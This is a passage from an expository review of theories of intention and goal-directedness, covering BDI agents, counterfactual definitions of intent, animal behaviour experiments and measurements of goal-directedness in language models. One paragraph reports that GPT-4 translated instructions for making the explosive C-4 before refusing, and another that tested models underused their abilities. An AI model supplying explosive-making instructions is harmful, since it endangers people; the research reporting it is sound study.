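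Intending an outcome p requires more. The agent must have a persistent goal of having brought p about by its own actions, and of having believed beforehand that it was about to do so. It also must not have been aiming to avoid the events that bring p about. This last condition rules out another deviant causal chain, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He has caused the death he wanted, but he was trying not to hit anyone on the road.

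Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker commitment, in which the agent may drop its goal if some stated condition no longer seems to hold. If the robot's goal depends on the dispatcher wanting the parcel delivered, a radio message cancelling the delivery is enough to stop the robot. Without that condition, the robot has to carry on, because the delivery is neither finished nor impossible.

### Three kinds of commitment

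*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, as Bratman did. Agents designed this way are called BDI agents, after the three attitudes. Rao and Georgeff represent each possible world as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. An agent has a set of trees for its beliefs, one for its goals and one for its intentions. It forms its goals by selecting the branches it wants from its belief trees, and its intentions by selecting the branches it will try to follow from its goal trees.

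This account doesn't define intentions by how long they last, so a designer can choose a separate rule for when an agent drops them. Rao and Georgeff give three such rules. In the table, φ is the intended outcome, ◇ means "eventually", and "optional" means "on at least one branch".

| Commitment | The agent goes on intending φ until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ has come about | BEL(φ) |
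| Single-minded | it believes φ has come about, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes φ has come about, or no longer has φ as a goal it could reach | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Rao and Georgeff require an agent's intentions to be among its goals, and they require the agent to believe that it can achieve its goals. The robot at the locked door therefore can't believe the notice and still intend to deliver the parcel. If the robot is blindly committed, it must keep that intention until it believes it has delivered the parcel, so it has to disbelieve the notice. It may do so forever, because "until" in this logic doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever believe it has delivered the parcel.

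A single-minded robot believes the notice, gives up and goes back to its dock, as version three does. But if the office stays open and the dispatcher cancels the delivery while the robot is in the lift, the robot completes the delivery anyway because it is still possible.

An open-minded robot can stop in the lift if the cancellation removes the delivery from its goals. It could also drop the delivery of useless door signs, as version four does. However, the rule doesn't restrict what may change the robot's goals, so a robot that gave up the goal of delivering its parcel whenever it turned a corner would also be open-minded.

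### The control loop

A logic describes how an agent's attitudes fit together, but a program also has to update them in some order. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, a 2001 paper, set out a standard loop for BDI agents, which comes to this:

```
 1  set the starting beliefs and intentions, with no plan
 2  repeat for ever:
 3      take in an observation
 4      revise the beliefs to fit it
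 5      if this is a time to reconsider:
 6          work out the options
 7          choose which of them to intend
 8          if the plan no longer suits the beliefs and intentions:
 9              make a new plan
10      if the plan has any steps left:
11          carry out the next step and cross it off
```

At line 1, the delivery robot has a map, a list of tenants and perhaps a delivery that the dispatcher has assigned. On each pass, it reads its camera and sensors (line 3) and updates its beliefs (line 4). For example, if it sees a trolley in the corridor, it marks the trolley on its map.

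Line 5 quickly tests whether the robot should think any further. If so, the robot works out its options at line 6, which might be to finish the delivery, collect a second parcel or recharge, and chooses among them at line 7. Both steps take account of what the robot already intends, so it can accept a second parcel for the same floor and rule out one that would make it late for the delivery. Bratman described this filtering in the example of the traveller choosing between a limousine and a cab.

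The robot checks its plan at line 8. If the trolley blocks the planned route, the robot finds another at line 9 without changing its intention. It then carries out a single step (lines 10 and 11) and returns to line 3, so it looks at its surroundings between steps.

The robot checks its plan only if the answer at line 5 is yes. If the answer is no, the robot can mark the trolley on its map and then drive into it, because it never compares its new belief with its plan. A designer can prevent this by moving lines 8 and 9 outside the test, so that the robot checks its route every time and its purpose only when the answer at line 5 is yes.

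According to Schut and Wooldridge, the test at line 5 would ideally return true exactly when further thought would change the agent's intentions. The agent can't be sure of that without doing the thinking, so the test has to be an estimate. Designs have ranged from "bold" agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, to "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity.

The three kinds of commitment mostly concern line 7. There, a blindly committed robot always keeps an unfinished delivery, a single-minded robot removes it once delivery seems impossible, and an open-minded robot also removes it when its goals change. But even an open-minded robot will keep a pointless intention as long as the answer at line 5 is no.

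### Must a patient intend the pain?

Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. Under Cohen and Levesque's definitions, she can choose only futures she thinks possible, and in all of those the filling hurts. Every future she chooses therefore includes pain, which makes pain one of her goals. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot has the goal of wearing down its tyres.

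Cohen and Levesque reply that the pain is a goal but not a persistent one. If the dentist mentions a better anaesthetic, the patient will drop the pain as a goal, even though she doesn't believe that it has happened or that it never will. She can't drop the filling so easily, so she intends the filling and not the pain. This reply depends on the possibility that she will stop believing that fillings hurt. If she keeps believing it for as long as she intends to have one, she will never drop the pain first, and the pain counts as a persistent goal.

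Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by loosening the link between goals and beliefs. For every tree the patient believes possible, she must have a goal tree that fits inside it, but she may also have other goal trees. One of these can contain a painless filling, even though she doesn't believe painless fillings exist. Something counts as her goal only if it is true in all her goal trees, so pain is no longer a goal, and she doesn't intend it.

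This solves the logical problem, but the logic allows both a patient who intends the pain and one who doesn't, and it doesn't specify what makes a real patient one or the other. Under counterfactual definitions, the patient intends the filling and not the pain because she would still go if the filling were painless, but would stay at home if her tooth were already sound.

### If it would have happened anyway

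In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe an agent by its beliefs about what causes what, the probabilities it assigns, and a utility function, which scores how much the agent wants each possible outcome. They assume the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the average of those scores weighted by each outcome's probability.

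An agent that does action *a* "intends to affect" a set of variables *O* if there is a set *O′* that includes all of *O* and meets two conditions:

1. For at least one alternative action *a′*, EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values that *a* would have given it).
2. No smaller set within *O′* meets condition 1.

In other words, once *O′* is settled, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*. The alternatives come from a "reference set" of actions, which the person applying the definition has to choose.

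*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with an example. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Suppose Bob values the insurance payment at 100, the loss of the garage at −40, his guilt about the car at −5, and the risk of arrest for arson at −10. Lighting the fire is then worth 100 − 40 − 5 − 10 = 45 to him, and not lighting it is worth 0. We can secure each effect in turn and see whether Bob still has a reason to light the fire.

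| What happens even if Bob lights no fire | Value to Bob of not lighting it | Did he intend this effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 100, which is more than 45 | Yes |
| Something else destroys Alice's car | −5, which is less than 45 | No |
| Lightning burns down the garage, with the same results as Bob's fire | 100 − 40 − 5 = 55, which is more than 45 | Yes, as a means |

Bob intends to burn down the garage, even though he would rather keep it, because doing so gets him the money. Condition 2 is needed because a combination of outcomes can meet condition 1 even when one of them is unnecessary. If the insurer paid and something else destroyed the car, not lighting the fire would be worth 95, so the payment and the car's destruction together meet condition 1. But the payment meets it alone, so condition 2 excludes the car's destruction.

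The larger set *O′* allows the definition to cover people who act for several reasons. In a case from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 80. If only Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same is true if only Sibella were going to die anyway. Testing one death at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect both.

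### Which outcome, and in which circumstances

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular outcomes: an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to affect the corresponding variable, thinks the outcome possible, and expects no other possible outcome to be better.

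Ward and colleagues found a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that an agent intends the best possible outcome. Suppose a program recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program its highest reward, although its recommendations can't make anyone fall asleep. The definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best outcome, and doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, even though it picked the videos for that purpose.

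Ward and colleagues' own definition deals with outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting fixes everything that is left to chance. They also speak of the agent's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in setting *e* if:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and for each variable in *Y* a set of settings, with *e* among the settings for every variable in *O*.
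2. For some alternative policy π̂, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable in *Y* fixed, in its chosen settings only, at the value π would have given it).
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings would do.

The video program now intends the user to watch in the settings where the user is awake. When the user is asleep, the app keeps running whatever the program recommends, so condition 3 excludes those settings. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Chisholm's driver therefore did not intentionally kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian, because he did not think the pedestrian was his uncle.

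Whether an outcome counts as intended can still depend on which variables are used to model the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one man. In one version, the side track loops back to the main line, so the five survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, but a defendant in court would have good reason to argue for two.

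What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down another that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her.

These definitions capture what lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person was almost certain to cause. Someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane may not intend the passengers' deaths under the counterfactual test, but a court can still convict them of murder.

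### What an observer needs to know

The two families formalise different uses of the word "intention" that Anscombe distinguished. Persistent goals and BDI commitments are intentions for the future, whereas Ward and colleagues aim to define the intention *with which* an agent acts. For example, a robot delivering a parcel might work out its best move from scratch every second. It can pass the counterfactual test at each step, since it would do something else if the parcel were already delivered, but it has no commitment because it remembers no plan from one second to the next. Ward and colleagues say their definition does include commitment, because a policy covers the agent's future decisions. That claim seems too strong, because an agent with a policy for next week may still replace it tomorrow.

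The families also require different knowledge of the agent's internal states. To apply Rao and Georgeff's rules, an observer must identify the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and track them over time. This is easy in a BDI program because the programmer has stored each under its own name. A neural network has no such labels, and Ward and colleagues argue that BDI frameworks are unsuitable for assessing machine-learning systems. Their own main definition uses the agent's utilities and its beliefs about causes instead of a stored intention, but these utilities and beliefs are also hard to find in a network.

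They therefore offer a behavioural version. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, subject to the same rule against including more than necessary. For example, someone from the firm could take the parcel from the robot in the lobby. Version two would stop, so it intended the delivery, but version one would still drive to the third floor without the parcel.

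Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and main definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems satisfy this assumption, and Ward and colleagues admit that without it, any system that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural test. The test can also miss an intention if the agent doesn't notice that the outcome is secure, as when a BDI robot puts off reconsidering.

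They tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the question mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. It is hard to tell a language model that an outcome is already secured without also changing what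 else it knows about the situation.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines an intention quotient, which measures the degree of intention in agents whose actions have uncertain results. It compares the agent's policy with the policies that would make an outcome most and least likely. If a car's probability of hitting a pedestrian could range from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on how it drove, and its actual driving made the probability 0.4, the quotient is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75. Calculating this requires a model of the environment but no access to the car's beliefs or utilities. However, a high quotient alone can't distinguish aims from side effects. Bob would get the maximum score for destroying Alice's car, because he could only light the fire or not light it, and lighting it made that outcome more likely.

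### What language-model agents lack

A language-model agent also works in a loop. The model reads its task and the results so far, chooses a tool, and reads what the tool returns. The agent's goal and plan are often just sentences in the text the model reads. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older designs, including BDI, with language-model agents as they stood in late July 2026, covering eight families of general software for running agents and 42 more specialised systems.

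Some research prototypes already have much of the BDI design. They keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans outside the language model, detect when the agent departs from its intended course, or revise a plan that is failing. Fan and Lan did not find a commitment mechanism that developers could reuse across systems and that covered an intention from start to finish. Such a mechanism would determine when the agent continues, reconsiders, delegates, suspends or abandons a task, and when it may change its method without changing its goal. They also did not find a BDI-style system that learned from experience when to reconsider.

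General agent software has features that look similar, such as saving an agent's state to resume later or handing a task to another agent. But Fan and Lan point out that a saved task is not a commitment in the BDI sense unless the system also records why the task is still active and what would justify dropping it. Without such a record, an agent may drift from its goal over a long task or settle too early on an approach that is consistent but mistaken.

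Fan and Lan propose storing each intention outside the model, with its goal, reasons, plan and conditions for reconsidering, and having a separate controller decide what happens to it. The model could then propose a new goal but could not adopt one just by writing it down. Their gradings of existing systems are provisional and come from a single coder. They don't claim that the older mechanisms would make today's agents perform better, but they have designed experiments to test this. The proposal would fail if agents kept outdated commitments, repeatedly switched back and forth, or stopped too soon.

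## Goal-directed behaviour and how to test for it

A system can pursue a goal without having intentions. A thermostat keeps a room close to 20°C without making plans or decisions. If such a simple device can be goal-directed, we need tests to identify what a thermostat and a rat looking for food have that a falling stone lacks, and what the rat has that the thermostat lacks.

### Steering by error

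A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on if the temperature is below the setting. The heating warms the room, which changes the next measurement, and the thermostat turns the heating off when the room reaches the set temperature. This is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and responds in a way that reduces the difference.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed calling behaviour teleological, or directed at an end, when negative feedback controls it. This definition doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, as talk of purposes had seemed to do, which made many scientists distrust it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is steered by a signal about the ship's present direction, not by the future collision. The paper also describes a patient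 with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. As the glass nears his mouth, his corrections overshoot and his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. He intends to drink, so a person can have an intention without the feedback needed to carry it out.

Feedback depends on what the system measures. A thermostat warmed by a nearby lamp will leave the rest of the room cold. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in living things. Blood has to clot when a vessel is injured, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect injury as such. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. It is usually reliable, but clots sometimes form when they shouldn't and block an artery. For Hill and colleagues,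 behaviour is goal-directed when it can go right or wrong in this way, even without intention or consciousness.

### Persistence and plasticity

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in testing for goal-directed behaviour by looking for two features. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find that course from many starting points. A thermostat shows persistence when it warms a room again after someone opens a window, and plasticity when it reaches 20°C whether the room started at 12°C or 17°C.

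Dung beetles are a more impressive example. A beetle shapes a piece of dung into a ball and rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, walking backwards with its head down, since other beetles at the pile may try to steal it. In *The Dung Beetle Dance*, Baird, Byrne and colleagues (2012) let beetles choose a direction and roll their balls into a narrow tunnel, then turned the tunnel through 180° in under two seconds. Of 40 beetles, 19 climbed onto the ball and rotated on top of it, a behaviour known as the dance. Eighteen of those then reversed direction, as did one beetle that hadn't danced. The other 21 kept rolling the wrong way, so persistence in the original direction is only a tendency.

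When the experimenters covered the tunnel with black paper, only three of 21 beetles danced and none changed direction. They evidently needed to see the turn, because feeling it was not enough. In another trial, the experimenters shaded the sun and used a mirror to make it appear on the opposite side of the sky. Fifteen of 32 beetles danced and turned round, although nothing had moved them.

Babcock and McShea report a related experiment from 2013, in which Marie Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky. The beetles could no longer find their way from the dung pile. Their legs and muscles still worked, but no animal can walk straight for long without an outside reference, because small errors add up. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetle from outside, and they use "agency" only for guidance from within.

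The beetle's goal is harder to identify. The mirror experiment suggests that it keeps a fixed angle to the sun, even if this takes it back the way it came. The review *Varieties of visual navigation in insects* calls the behaviour "goalless orientation" because the beetle has no destination. But if a goal is any state that behaviour tends to bring about, being far from the pile is one. The beetle is also less resourceful than Romeo. When Baird and colleagues shut a door at the end of the tunnel, all 22 beetles danced and then rolled straight into the door again.

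Persistence and plasticity are easy to observe, but they may classify too many things as goal-directed. A stone dropped down a well shows both, since it keeps falling after it bounces off the side and reaches the bottom from different starting points. Babcock and McShea accept that the stone is minimally goal-directed. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently. A furnace meets this requirement because it can burn at any room temperature, whereas a pendulum does not, because the force that returns it to the centre depends directly on how far it has been pushed.

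Definitions that rely on what a system would do have another problem, which Tugby (2024) compares to the difficulty of defining dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, a beetle under a shield would not return to its course, but it seems wrong to say that the shield has removed its goal. So we have to test a system in conditions where it can get the information it uses.

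### Goal or habit?

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because food has so often followed pressing in the past. The rat would keep pressing in either case, so psychologists distinguish the two explanations by changing the value of the food.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever but supplied no pellets, the rats that had come to refuse the pellet they had worked for pressed less than the others.

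All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. They also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant, because pressing brought nothing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests that combining goals with new knowledge in this way may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. It distinguishes goals from habits, which may continue when they no longer make sense.

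Training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever pressed it less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Longer training doesn't always have this effect. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it in people.

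A second test removes or reverses the connection between the action and its outcome. L. J. Hammond (1980) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then began giving them water just as often when they didn't press, and they pressed much less. Wayne Hershberger (1986) reversed the connection for chicks by building a runway where a food bowl moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached it, and came closer if the chick walked away. Running towards food looks goal-directed, but the chicks could not stop doing it even when it drove the food away.

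A thermostat would fail this test too, because it corrects errors in temperature but cannot detect when its corrections have stopped working. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would respond to a cold room by cooling it, and would continue for as long as the room stayed cold.

These experiments bear on the claim that agents become brittle when others give them their goals. Nobody had assigned a goal to the rats that earned 500 pellets. They had learned to press for food they wanted, and practice alone seems to have made them inflexible. The less practised rats were goal-directed in the strict sense but showed no sign of intentions in Bratman's sense, since they could have decided afresh before each press without following a plan.

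### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that only seems to have a purpose. It paralyses a cricket for its young to eat, leaves it at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

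Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and it broke the routine after four, four and seven repetitions. Wooldridge apparently took the story from a popular science book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out.

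The largest study Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps inspected the burrow every time, ten broke the loop, five stopped looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So the repetition is fairly common, but not every wasp keeps it up.

Going into the hole first may also be useful. Brockmann thought that prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noted that some of them need to go inside to turn round and get into position. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope lose its caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt, it held the caterpillar above the hole with its legs while it turned.

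In the cricket test, as in the tests on rats, researchers look at whether an animal stops an action once it has become useless. But the test shows rigidity only if inspecting the nest again is useless to the wasp, which the people who retold the story never checked. The test also covers only one small step in a long process. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends found that a related wasp visits several nests, checks how much food each larva has left, and adjusts the number of caterpillars it brings later that day or even the next. An animal can therefore adjust how much food it brings even if it follows a fixed routine when taking the food into the nest.

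### The intentional stance

Dennett's own theory approaches such cases differently, by distinguishing three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as with a falling stone. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is the practical way to predict what a good chess program will do. Few people could calculate its next move from its code, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

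For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. He was willing to include thermostats, in a very modest sense. A thermostat can have beliefs and desires in this sense without having intentions, because beliefs and desires are enough to predict what it does. If we also attributed an intention to it, we would expect it, for example, to keep to a plan or rule out options that conflicted with the plan, and it does neither.

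To meet the worry that the stance is too easy to take, Dennett requires that talk of desires improve our predictions. We could say that a stone wants to stay where it is and correctly predict that it will, but we can already predict that from physics.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

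MEG(π, U) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and U is a utility function for the supposed goal. The sum covers all of the system's decisions. In each, the system observes *s* and chooses *d* from *n* options, and E averages over what it does under π. Each *m* is a model of a system that achieves U to some degree and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The models range from very bad to perfect at achieving U, so a system that pursues its goal imperfectly can still count as goal-directed. The "max" selects the model that best predicts the system's decisions.

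Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
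| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the top score, since it is unlikely to avoid it every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give this mouse a negative score instead.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and the best possible agent's score fell because many routes now led to success. If a system can't affect an outcome at all, its score for that outcome is zero. The second delivery robot therefore scores highly for delivering parcels while the office is open, but scores zero once nothing it does can get the parcel delivered, even if it keeps trying. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in given conditions,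 so it can't by itself identify an agent that keeps pursuing a goal after conditions have changed.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean we tested the wrong goal.

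### Does a language model try its best?

MEG doesn't separate how hard a system tries from how able it is. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may score 0.19 even though it is doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

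In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get an accurate height. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Towers from two random blocks average 16 cm. Suppose also that the model measures well enough to average 17.6 cm when it takes care, but its towers actually average 16.8 cm. It gained 0.8 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.6 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5.

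Everitt and colleagues assessed what each model could do by giving it the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any.

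The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to instructions, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

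A low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of effort. Training may have taught the models to finish quickly, in which case they were balancing the user's goal against another one. Some weaker models got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly, so a high number of measurements isn't always a sign of diligence. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, but the distinction between ability and effort still applies.

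### Is there a fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model we chose for it, not a property of the system itself.

They argue, in part, that behaviour doesn't settle what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Each description of the goal gives a different utility function and perhaps a different score, and we can always make the description more specific.

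But experiments can rule out many of these descriptions. Adams and Dickinson's rats treated the two kinds of pellet differently, so they were working for something more specific than food in general. More experiments would narrow the goal further, though never to a single description. Goals are therefore hard to specify completely, but they aren't a matter of opinion, because once we choose an outcome to test, the animal's behaviour determines the result.

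Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the choice of model affects the result. MacDermott and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a set of probabilities, but if two mice compete for the cheese, each may base its move on what it expects the other to do. Models that allow for this quickly become too large to compute, which is a serious practical problem for measuring AI agents that deal with people and each other. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, so the mice may still have goals.

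They add that anyone who follows Dennett has already given up objectivity, because several interpretations of a system can be equally good if they all predict well. Dennett disagreed. He held that we can see beliefs and desires only by taking the intentional stance, but that whether the stance works is an objective fact. There may be no fact about which of two equally predictive interpretations is right, but there are still facts about which interpretations fail.

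Realists go further and expect to find goals inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, for example, proposes to intervene on systems to distinguish those that store information about a goal from those that merely appear to have one. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence against the realists, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. It may be easier to find a goal in what a network computes as it runs.

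In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to find its way across grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, which on average placed the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right according to the decoded map. These mistakes look like those of an agent pursuing its goal with a poor map.

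Arghal and colleagues also gave the model a test similar to those used on rats. The model picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17 per cent of runs when they removed the door, which made the key useless. So its behaviour depended mostly on whether the key helped, although something like a habit remained, perhaps because keys are usually worth having in the games described in its training data. The test compares two situations, so it doesn't require a complete description of the model's goal.

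Their evidence about the model's internal map is less conclusive. If the model uses this map to choose its moves, changing the map should change those moves. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. They could alter the model's choices only by changing every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing every layer where the model processes the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the decoded map.

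## What makes a goal an agent's own

Experiments can show that a delivery robot is pursuing a goal without showing whether the goal is the robot's own or only its dispatcher's. Philosophers and biologists have proposed four tests of ownership, based on where the goal came from, whether the agent guides itself towards it, whether the goal keeps the agent in existence, and whether the agent approves of it. Each test seems to give the right answer in some cases but a badly wrong one in others.

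### Where the goal came from

On the simplest test, a goal is not an agent's own if something else put it there. This seems right for a robot lawnmower. It may steer round the flower beds and go back for patches it has missed, but its owner is the one who wants short grass, and an engineer wrote the program the mower follows.

Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, uses the lawnmower in an argument about animals. The argument builds on *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), in which the biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that a bird starting its migration and an insect selecting its host plant act purposefully because they have been "programmed" to do so. It runs roughly as follows:

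1. An animal's behaviour depends on what it senses. We can write this as B = f(Γ), where Γ stands for everything the animal senses, B for its behaviour, and f for the rule that connects them.
2. If something outside a system designed its rule, then the designer, and not the system, is the real cause of what the system does.
3. An engineer designed the lawnmower's rule, so the lawnmower does not cause its own behaviour.
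4. Natural selection designed the animal's rule, because animals that responded in useful ways left more offspring.
5. So the animal does not cause its own behaviour either.

If an animal doesn't even cause its own behaviour, it is hard to see how the goal of that behaviour could be its own.

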